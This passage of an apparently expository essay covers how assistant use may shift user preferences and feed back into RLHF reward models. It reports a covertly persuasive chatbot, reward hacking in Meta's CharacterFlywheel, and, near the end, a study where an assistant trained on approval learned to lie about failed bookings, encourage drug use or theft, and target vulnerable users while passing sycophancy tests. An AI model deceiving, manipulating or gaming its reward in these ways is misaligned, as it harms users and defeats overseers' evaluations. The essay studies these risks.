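Political opinions proved much harder to change by stealth. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so only when a conversation gave it a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end a randomly chosen group of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

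Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects amount to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the service. Even then, 40% never encountered it. If all the effect fell on the 60% who did, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations for them, still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

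A reward model's influence doesn't depend on such openings. Basic income came up in an average of only two or three conversations per person, even though participants were paid to have at least ten a week. The length, tone and agreeableness a reward model encourages are present in nearly every response. The trial is good evidence that occasional, disguised arguments do little, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a style people encounter every day.

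Before their main trial, Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test that gives a rare indication of how long an effect lasts. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive or balanced about it. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. At this rate, the effect would halve about every four weeks, though the margins of error allow for much faster or slower fading. In the earlier equations, this looks like a pull back towards the original attitude. The pull would do little to stop a loop if people kept using the assistant and so kept renewing the effect.

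Using an assistant can make people more alike, even when it flatters each of them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants said which way they were leaning before they made a decision, which in one task was whether to send another person a substantial amount of money or little to nothing. The ordinary chatbot mostly gave people arguments for what they already favoured, yet talking to it brought the two sides closer by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no conversation. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study predicted that it would drive the two sides further apart. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened the convergence but didn't turn it into divergence.

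Conlon and Schwardmann think people picked up useful information from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. Accuracy improved in the tasks that had right answers, so part of the convergence was probably learning. But choices also converged in tasks that were a matter of taste or values, where there was no correct answer to learn. The experiment measured decisions straight after the conversations, so it doesn't show whether people would later make similar decisions on their own.

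### Twenty-two months later

By contrast, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found people's wishes for AI almost unchanged after 22 months. In 2023, the 1,500 participants in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, each wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. *PRISM-X* brought 530 of them back in September 2025. By then, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%. Yet when they saw what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Of the themes in their descriptions, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50%.

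If using an assistant strongly affected these general wishes, such a large increase in use should have changed them more than this. But the 92% probably overstates how stable people's wishes were, because it is easy to agree with one's own words and most people like to think of themselves as consistent. The differences might have been greater if they had written new descriptions without seeing the old ones. Nearly half edited their text when given the chance. Kirk and colleagues call these edits small, but they averaged 121 characters, about the length of a sentence, in texts of only two to five sentences.

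Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't take part again, and those who returned may have been unusually content with AI or unusually settled in their views. They had also all lived through the same two years of new AI products and news, and there was no comparison group that had avoided them.

General descriptions can also miss small changes in preferences. Somebody who asked for clear and honest answers in 2023 will surely still want them in 2025, but may have a different idea of what a clear answer looks like. That change could alter which of two responses the person picks without making their old description seem wrong.

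*PRISM-X* contains some indirect evidence about preferences between responses. The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model on the 2023 ratings. One was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also adapted to each individual. In 2025, participants compared opening responses from four models without knowing which was which. They chose the individually adapted model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, a version without this training 22.0%, and a model given only a written description of the participant 17.7%. The preferences recorded in 2023 therefore still helped somewhat to predict choices two years later.

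Much of the trained models' advantage came from their longer answers, which people tended to pick. People apparently still preferred longer answers after two years of much heavier use. It is impossible to say whether that preference had grown or shrunk, because participants hadn't made the same comparisons in 2023. A small change would be hard to detect anyway, because even within a single session, people ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time.

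### Which preferences move

The experiments are strong evidence that using an assistant changes people's preferences. The changes seem largest where people have little at stake or little experience, as when choosing between synonyms or confiding in a chatbot for the first time. A month of personal conversations raised the share of people who would confide in an AI by around 10 points. Covert political arguments had about a tenth of that effect, and people's general descriptions of a good AI hardly changed in two years. People may form weak preferences on the spot but rely on firmer, existing ones elsewhere, which would explain this pattern. The pattern could also be an accident of what researchers chose to study, since no two of these experiments used the same measure.

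People often moved towards whatever they had been using, but not consistently. They tired of warm models even as they became attached to them, and they dropped "delve" once it was known as a chatbot's word. A single fixed value of *a* is therefore probably too simple for modelling the loop. The sign of *a* may differ between traits, and it may change over time for the same trait.

There is little evidence on how long the changes last. Most of the trials took their last measurement while people were still using the assistant or immediately afterwards. The effect of one conversation about social media was still detectable after three weeks, but a single session with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference to people's interest in AI companionship a month later. Developers may collect the next round of preference data months after an assistant's release, so a temporary effect would influence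 the successor's training data only if continued use sustained it.

Most importantly, a reward model learns which of two responses to the same prompt people pick, not whom they confide in, which words they say aloud or what they think of basic income. Someone who increasingly turns to a chatbot for comfort will supply more feedback, but may judge each pair of responses as before. None of these experiments assigned people at random to assistants with different styles, waited a few months and then had everyone choose between the same pairs of responses, which researchers would have to do to establish the second link for reward models.

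## How users' judgements become training data

If using an assistant changes which responses people prefer, that change reaches the next reward model only if developers train on those people's judgements. This is the third link in the loop, and its strength depends on who judges and which responses they compare. For example, someone who has come to prefer short answers can't show that preference when both responses are long.

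### Where the judgements come from

Professional annotators may be more exposed to the models they judge than anyone else. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with a new batch of judgements each week. Because developers want judgements on their newest models, annotators spend their working days reading those models' responses, sometimes before the public has seen them. Developers also give annotators detailed instructions on what to reward, so the judgements depend less on the annotators' own taste.

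Thumbs and emoji reactions come directly from users, but only a few users leave them. Engagement signals, such as whether someone sends another message, cover everyone but are harder to interpret, since people may keep talking because an answer was good or because they need to correct it.

On public voting sites such as Arena, visitors compare two responses, usually from different companies' models. The voters probably use assistants regularly, but seeing models from several companies gives them a better chance to express a taste that a single company's models neglect. Users' choices feed into training most directly with image generators such as Midjourney, which show several images for each request. Lambert reports that the companies behind these generators train on which image the user picks.

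Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model judges responses, often by following written principles. A fixed model doesn't get used to a style or tire of it, so it can't pass on changes in users' taste. But it can pass on older preferences from its own training, and it may judge differently from people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one response used personal information about them and the other did not. A language model judge predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it chose the personalised response considerably more often than they did. A developer relying on such judges could make each assistant more personalised than the last without users having asked for this or come to like it.

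### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on heart reactions. Users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts over thumbs because their meaning is clear and they were the best sign that a new user would still be active in the second week.

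The reward model learned from a million responses, a tenth of which had received a heart. It predicts the chance that a given response will get a heart, whereas the reward models described so far compare two responses. Every response without a heart counts as a negative example, even though most people who like a response don't react to it. The model therefore learns when people tend to press the heart as well as what they like. Many people pressed it at the end of a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.

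Han and colleagues first checked the reward model on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on its score. The versions' average scores on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. The team therefore suggests using the score to help decide which versions to release. A score learned from past users would then influence which version future users get, even if no version were trained on it.

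Next, the researchers trained three versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B that differed only in how much weight the heart score carried. In all three, a helpfulness score learned from annotators had a weight of 0.7 and a safety score had a weight of 0.3. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
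|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in the last row is 280 extra hearts per million messages. For the middle version, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats messages as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

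Both versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to people who had typed gibberish. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Hearts were of little use for improving accuracy because the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

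Han and colleagues describe only one round of training, so their results can't show what would happen if hearts from one version were used to train the next. Another round might well correct the farewells, because needless goodbyes would presumably earn few hearts and so weaken the association the reward model had learned. Cheerfulness could persist or grow, since users gave the cheerful versions more hearts. That increase isn't evidence that users' tastes changed, because random assignment made the groups alike and the new versions may simply have been better at earning hearts from people with the same tastes.

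### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* gives a rare account of repeated retraining. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta built 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It developed the first seven before the public launch and released the other eight afterwards, aiming to make conversations more engaging.

Meta starts each cycle by sampling recent conversations and removing private or unsafe material and near-duplicates. Annotators read these conversations, or have their own chats with the characters, and pick the more engaging of two responses. Meta retrains the reward model on these choices together with all earlier batches. It then generates several responses to each of a set of recent user messages, keeps the highest-scoring one if its score is high enough, and fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on the responses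 it kept, before applying reinforcement learning. Meta typically gives the new version to a random 10% of users for a week and compares them with another 10% who have the current one.

Meta took its main reward from annotators' choices and made only limited use of users' reactions. It trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs up or a thumbs down, or write a comment. It used only the predictions of continuing and thumbs up, and only to help select examples for fine-tuning. It kept them out of reinforcement learning because they were too easy to game. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. *CharacterFlywheel* connects this bias with the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also often skipped clarifying questions and rewarded the final answer, so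 the model that predicted thumbs favoured wordy answers over questions.

Seven of the eight public versions increased both how often people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and how much they used them when they did, by up to 19.4%. The exception, version 12, barely changed the first measure and lowered the second by 2.9%. The reward model had scored version 12 higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from the public but only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing, which suggests that training had exploited quirks in the reward model. Emojis had also become much more common in versions 11 and 12.

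Meta responded by changing its annotation guidelines and data to reduce emojis. It also decided that the reward model should prefer a new version to the old one on no more than 65% of prompts. In the earlier worked example, this cap would limit *k*, the policy's exaggeration.

The week-long tests can't show whether users' preferences changed over the nine months after the launch. The gains they measured may also fade, since the warm chatbots in the month-long trial lost most of their lead in engagement. Meta reports that total engagement kept growing, but not entirely because of the new models.

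The best available clue to whether preferences drifted is how well each reward model predicted later judgements. The table shows the percentage of annotators' choices that each model predicted correctly in four batches from late 2024.

| Reward model's data end in | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
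| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each model did much worse on batches collected after its training data ended. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the September model's accuracy fell from 61% on its own batch to about 50% on later ones, which is no better than guessing.

This is probably because each batch contained new kinds of conversations and responses that earlier reward models had not learned to judge. Rapid drift in preferences doesn't fit the pattern. If tastes had moved steadily, the September model should have done worse in December than in October, but it did about equally well. The December model also predicted the September choices slightly better than the September model did, which would be surprising if annotators had reversed many of their preferences in between. Tastes could still have changed slowly, but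 the large differences between batches would hide it.

*CharacterFlywheel* also shows how a style can persist without anyone preferring it. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The policy was copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations, which a previous version of the model had helped to write. Meta had good reason to keep using recent conversations, since a model trained on them produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on older ones. It therefore began to clean up the conversations as well as the reward model's data.

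### What other developers disclose

According to Lambert, collecting preference data is one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data together with its collection methods. NVIDIA has published the largest recent datasets. OpenAI published the instructions it gave annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Meta reported 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2. Reports on early versions of Claude also describe several rounds of training.

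These disclosures, which mostly concern old models, show that developers have long retrained on fresh judgements. The balance between human and AI feedback for the latest models is not public, and outsiders usually cannot tell which companies train on the side-by-side choices they collect from users.

Even Meta's unusually detailed accounts omit much of what matters for the loop, including how much the annotators used assistants outside work and whether the same annotators judged successive versions. Both systems also rely heavily on friendly conversation, in which taste matters more than in programming, for example. The third link clearly exists in some products, but nobody outside the companies can say how strong it is across the industry.

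### How the question shapes the answer

Preference data can change even when people's tastes don't, because developers change how they ask for judgements. After Meta revised its guidelines to discourage emojis, a reward model that scored emojis lower might have learned only the new guidelines rather than anything about users.

The vehicle experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show how easily the information on a screen can change people's judgements. In the first experiment, some participants saw the number of points each journey collected, while others saw how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but both groups' judgements moved towards the rule that matched the number they saw, compared with those of a group that saw neither. Each group had about 40 people, and both effects were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

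In the second experiment, the researchers taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two numbers and judge by it. Again, both groups followed their rule more closely than an untrained group did (p < 0.01). The researchers then trained new groups the same way but had them judge journeys in a different game, about a spaceship. The points rule carried over, but the rule about decisions did not, perhaps because learning to calculate it had tired people out.

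The third experiment, with nine people in each group, changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards the points rule (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly encouraged a different one.

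Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect of wording as relatively small, and the p-values make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. The tests count individual judgements, and each person made up to 50 of them, so a few unusual people could strongly affect the result for a group of nine or ten. The rules also differ only for sequences of decisions, whereas in most chatbot training people compare single responses. The first two experiments are better evidence that instructions and displays can change what people record, at least when those people have been taught exactly what everything is worth.

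People also reward features that nobody asked them about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the original PRISM data. In that dataset, 1,396 participants said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality, and then rated 29,347 responses. Length, formatting and refusal language were not on the list, but they were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities. This makes it more likely that the general descriptions in *PRISM-X* missed changes in taste.

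Written comments were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers, even in a different conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings. But most people had only about six conversations, too few to estimate each person's taste well. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's choices combined.

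The unasked-for features still affect what an assistant learns. Kirk and colleagues found that training on the PRISM ratings made a model wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. It became wordier even though the models that wrote the PRISM responses had been instructed to stay under 50 words. One round of training was enough to amplify these traits, and this kind of exaggeration starts the loop in the worked example.

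### How noise hides a shift or imitates one

People often disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants rejudged a total of 75 pairs of responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had originally found one response much better and 58.6% where they had found it only slightly better. With so few judgements, the true overall figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

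A larger study found more consistent answers to a very different question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Over three to five sessions, participants changed their answers to repeated comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so most often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

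Such noise can hide a real shift in preferences. Suppose everyone has a definite preference but records the opposite one time in five. Two answers from the same person will then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, as in the three-day test. If the share of people who truly prefer warm responses rises from 60% to 70%, the recorded share rises only from 56% to 62%. Detecting the smaller rise with the same confidence takes nearly three times as many judgements.

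Meta ran into this problem when it tested its reward models. Three annotators judged each pair of responses, and Meta trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. Accuracy measured against the judgement of one randomly chosen annotator was 59.0% both before and after training, so training seemed to have no effect. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

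A change in how often people make errors can also look like a change in their preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer warm responses throughout, but better instructions cut their errors from one in five judgements to one in ten. The recorded share of judgements favouring warmth then rises from 62% to 66%. The next reward model will score warmth higher, and the developer may conclude that people have come to like it more.

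Asking only some people again is riskier still. Suppose 60% truly prefer warm responses and the error rate stays at one in five. Of those who first chose the plain response, 36% will choose the warm one the second time. If a company asked only those users again, it would seem to have persuaded over a third of them, although nobody had changed their mind. If it had asked everyone again, the apparent switches in the two directions would have cancelled out.

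Judgements can also drift without an assistant's influence. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some participants seem to have simplified their reasoning and considered fewer facts about the patients.

Averaging over many people removes much of the random noise. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected judgements on advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves and compared the average preferences in each. The reliability of these averages was about 0.97 out of 1. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of speech and text, the averages for audio clips needed three or four raters per clip to be moderately reliable. Good reliability cost about nine times as much as using a single rater.

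Averaging annotators' ratings does not remove an error that most of them share. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who rated the harm of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, though the requests differed only in wording. If a phrasing misleads many annotators in the same way, adding more annotators won't correct the error. Agreement between two halves of the same dataset also doesn't show that people would give the same answers a year later.

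### What weakens the link

Some training data don't depend on anyone's taste. In mathematics, a developer can automatically mark the correct answer as preferred and the wrong one as rejected. The same method works for instructions such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g. These labels would stay the same even if people came to prefer confident wrong answers. But the checks measure only correctness, not whether an answer is warm, wordy or flattering.

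A written principle that assistants should not flatter people stays the same however much users come to enjoy flattery, but it is less fixed in practice because annotators have to interpret it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that annotators have considerable discretion in applying such principles and often apply them differently. An annotator used to effusive assistants may not notice mild flattery. A fixed AI judge would apply the principle more consistently, but with whatever biases it already had.

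Meta also tried to keep superficial features out of its data by filtering out pairs of responses that differed too much in length or number of emojis. The annotators' choices then reveal less about their taste for these features, so a change in that taste is less likely to affect the next reward model. However, developers can only filter for features they have thought of.

Keeping old data is a more general protection. In the worked example, with *a* at 0.2 and *k* at 2, people's taste for warmth rises from 1 to 1.2, 1.28 and 1.31 over successive generations when each reward model learns only from the latest judgements. If each model learns equally from all batches so far, taste rises more slowly, from 1 to 1.2, 1.24 and 1.26. It still reaches 1.33 eventually, because the share of data from before the first deployment keeps shrinking. If that share is held at half, taste levels off at 1.25.

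Developers already have another reason to pool their data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with small models and compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next. Combining the preference data from every round worked best by a wide margin. Over the rounds, the reward models agreed more closely with the judge, and reward hacking declined, though it never quite disappeared. For most methods, improvement slowed after three rounds.

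The judge in these experiments was a larger reward model that never changed, so its agreement with the assistant grew only because the assistant learned the judge's preferences. With real people as judges, agreement could also grow because the assistant changes what they prefer.

Old data also become less useful as assistants change. Meta's September reward model was barely better than chance on some batches collected weeks later, and Lambert warns that data a developer can't use promptly often become outdated. Developers therefore have good reason to keep buying new judgements, which are the most likely to come from people who have spent months using the previous model.

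## When training rewards a model for changing its users

In the worked example about warmth, people's taste rose from 1 to 1.33 as a side effect, and training did not reward the policy for changing anyone. Training can also favour a response because it changes the user, if the changed user then gives higher ratings. The two cases may look the same from outside, but they differ in whether the assistant would have learned the same behaviour if its responses had no effect on later feedback.

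Training that rewards a model for influencing its users consistently pushes it towards whatever changes in them raise the reward. Changes that are only a side effect can go in any direction, and may even make users harder to please.

### A user whose preferences can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the assistant takes an action, and the action affects the reward and the probability of each possible next state. The reward function, which sets the value of each action, never changes.

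Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, R_θ, in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The symbol θ stands for the person's current frame of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The assistant's action can now change the person as well as the world:

probability of the next state and frame of mind = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the action, and s′ and θ′ are the values of s and θ one step later. A person can reward the same action differently before and after the change.

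Suppose a novelist sends an assistant a chapter a week for two weeks. The assistant can criticise the chapter, praise it or give no feedback, which she always values at 0. At first she values criticism at 1 and praise at −2. After a week of praise, she values praise at 5 and criticism at −3. A week of criticism or no feedback doesn't change her preferences.

| Assistant's behaviour | Total by her preferences at the time | Total by her original preferences | Total by her changed preferences |
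|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises both chapters | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Praises both chapters | 3 | −4 | 10 |
| Gives no feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training counts only one week's reward, criticism scores higher than praise, 1 to −2. If it counts both weeks, the assistant does best by praising both chapters, because her new enthusiasm in the second week more than makes up for her irritation in the first. Praising both chapters is also the worst option by the preferences she started with.

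People's preferences also change on their own, so Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an assistant that does nothing. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have with the inactive assistant. The novelist's assistant has such an incentive over two weeks but not over one.

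### How far ahead training looks

The horizon is the number of steps whose rewards training takes into account. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points the first time Bob is exposed to conspiracy theories and gains 100 each time after that. It therefore breaks even over a horizon of two steps and gains more than it loses if the horizon is three steps or longer.

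They also prove that this kind of influence always increases total reward over a long enough horizon, provided that the person has only two possible sets of preferences, the change is irreversible, and the average reward is higher after it. In the novelist's case, the reward rises from 1 a week to 5. Even if the first week of praise lost 100 points instead of 2, praise would yield a higher total from the 27th week. But real preferences often change back. The chatbot that praised social media had lost a good part of its effect on attitudes after three weeks, and a change that fades between conversations may never make up for the reward lost in producing it.

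A system with a short horizon can still have an incentive to change its users. A recommender that counts only the next click will always choose clickbait, even though clickbait disillusions people and makes them enjoy its later recommendations less. With a longer horizon, the system would take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They conclude that no horizon is safe in general, because a long one lets the system gain reward by influencing users slowly, while a short one leaves out the harm that influence does later.

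In standard RLHF, the reward model scores one response at a time and learns from judgements people made right after reading a response. A response may still get a high score by flattering or misleading the rater, but it gets no reward for making the rater easier to please later.

Some developers see this short-sightedness as a defect. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) criticises existing methods for overlooking the long-term value of conversations. It trains an assistant against a simulated user and uses the predicted chance that the user will end the conversation as a reward signal. If training rewarded an assistant for keeping people talking, it would reinforce any behaviour that made them reluctant to leave.

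Memory also lets one conversation affect the next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes training on real conversations with a reward model that takes into account a user's long-term history. The method still scores individual turns, so it doesn't by itself reward slow influence. But an assistant that remembers a user has more information about what will influence them, and could build on the influence it has already had.

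*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to train a model to act with foresight without rewarding it for later outcomes. Each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. The novelist's assistant would be rewarded for criticism if the overseer thought it would improve her book, but not for the pleasure she later took in praise. The method is only as good as the overseer's judgement, and an overseer who had used flattering assistants for years might think praise was good for the novelist.

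### Choosing among short-sighted models

A developer can train every version of an assistant to maximize only immediate reward and still reward influence on users when choosing between versions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this effect in very simple environments. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and they tested whether changes to the training method would make the learner act on it.

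In one test, an agent repeatedly decides whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 points now and raises it by 1 point in the next round. The agents learned only from their current reward, so they should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training they almost never did. Krueger and colleagues then trained many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Agents that happened to cooperate benefited in later rounds, so they scored higher and were more likely to be copied.

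More surprisingly, this also happened when the procedure compared agents after every round, apparently too soon for cooperation to bring any benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is already benefiting from that. The same correlation led Q-learning, a common learning method, to wrongly favor cooperation even without selection among agents. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

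Successive assistants could benefit from a similar correlation. If a new version is as flattering as the previous one, it might beat a more critical version even in a very short test, because the previous version has already accustomed users to flattery.

Developers choose among versions by how users respond. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate updates to GPT-4o in spring 2025 and tested a handful on some users. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate people. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, and decided to withdraw it two days later after complaints about its sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*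 (2025) confirms that the company released the update because of positive signals from users. It adds that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward for the first time, which probably contributed to the problem.

These results show a company selecting on something that covers a longer period than a single response, but as with Meta's hearts, they don't show that anyone's preferences changed. OpenAI explains in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It could also show that they have become attached. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's attachment to warm models grew while their enjoyment of them declined.

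Such a selection counts effects only over roughly the length of the test. On the novelist's figures, a one-week comparison would favour the version that criticises her and a two-week comparison the version that praises her. Using longer measures, the obvious lesson of the HH episode, is therefore riskier than it seems. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as quoted by Willison, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it has since said that it is improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Longer measures should catch flattery that people come to regret, as they do with clickbait, but could reward flattery that people come to like.

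*Long-term Measurements* has the same difficulty. It recommends turning long-run data about users, including changes in their preferences, into training rewards or constraints. If an assistant can influence a measure of someone's well-being without improving the well-being itself, rewarding the measure will encourage it to do so.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, a remedy that rotates learners among copies of the environment so that each inherits the consequences of another's actions. It reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level in most of the simple tests but failed in their simulation of a recommender system. A developer could try something similar by testing each version of an assistant on people who had been using a different version. Even if this removed the reward for influence, the assistant might still change people incidentally.

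### When users or markets do the selecting

Selection can occur even when no developer compares versions, because people post some of an assistant's output online and later models train on it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulated this process with planning puzzles. A small model attempted 1,000 puzzles of each of three types, a program kept the correct solutions, and the next generation trained on all the solutions kept so far. After five generations, the models solved about three times as many puzzles as the original in two types and five times as many in the third.

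Corrêa and colleagues prove that this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1 if someone keeps an output and 0 otherwise. Nobody writes this reward function down, and it may conflict with a model's safety training. However, each output gets credit only for being kept itself, so if one answer makes people more willing to keep the next, the next answer gets the credit. Training could therefore reinforce influence on users only indirectly, as when the same style changes people's preferences and is then kept more often because of that change. The puzzles can't show whether this happens, because they were checked by a program whose preferences couldn't change as a person's might.

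Other researchers deliberately include a model's influence in what they optimize. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks in which the reward function depends on the policy in use. Their algorithm makes small changes to the policy and compares the resulting total rewards, including any effect of those changes on the reward function. They prove that it finds a performatively optimal policy, whereas ordinary retraining would at best find a performatively stable one. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the policy's influence be weak compared with a term in the objective that keeps the policy's choices varied.

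For the novelist, criticism and praise are both stable, since each suits the preferences it produces in her. Praise is optimal because it eventually earns 5 points a week instead of 1. Chen and Huang treat the optimal policy as the goal, which makes sense for a self-driving car that must account for pedestrians' reactions. If the reward is the approval of an assistant's own users, the same algorithm would search for the change in those users that makes them easiest to please. Comparing slightly different assistants on live users is a crude version of that search.

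### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what an assistant learns when it is trained on users' approval. A language model played the users and gave thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on these ratings over several rounds. Users disliked hearing that a booking had failed, so the assistant learned to tell them it had succeeded. It also learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted encouragement. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had started with safety training.

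In a further experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and behaved properly with everyone else. After training, it scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. If an assistant changed the preferences of such a small group, a developer who looked only at averages would probably miss that change too.

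The behaviour was difficult to prevent. Adding examples of safe conduct to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but it backfired in the booking task. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

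Most of these results concern people whose preferences stay the same. The susceptible therapy users wanted encouragement from the beginning, and the assistant learned to identify them. Only one of the four settings rewarded the assistant for changing someone. In that setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated later messages higher. The assistant learned not to mention the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

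The study also involved no real users, and its conversations were only one or two turns long. Experiments with up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm, apparently because training became unstable. The study is therefore good evidence that training on approval can be dangerous, but weak evidence about long horizons.

The experiment also suggests that users are easier to target than paid annotators, because the assistant normally knows nothing about the annotators. Annotators lose this protection when they chat with the model themselves, as some did for *CharacterFlywheel*.

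### Which preferences should count?

If an assistant can change someone's preferences, the goal of satisfying them is ambiguous. The usual training objective adds up rewards without specifying whether they come from the person before, during or after the influence, so whose preferences count depends on how developers happen to collect and use their data. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to resolve the ambiguity and find none satisfactory. The table applies each to the novelist.

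| Preferences that count | Similar existing approach | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|
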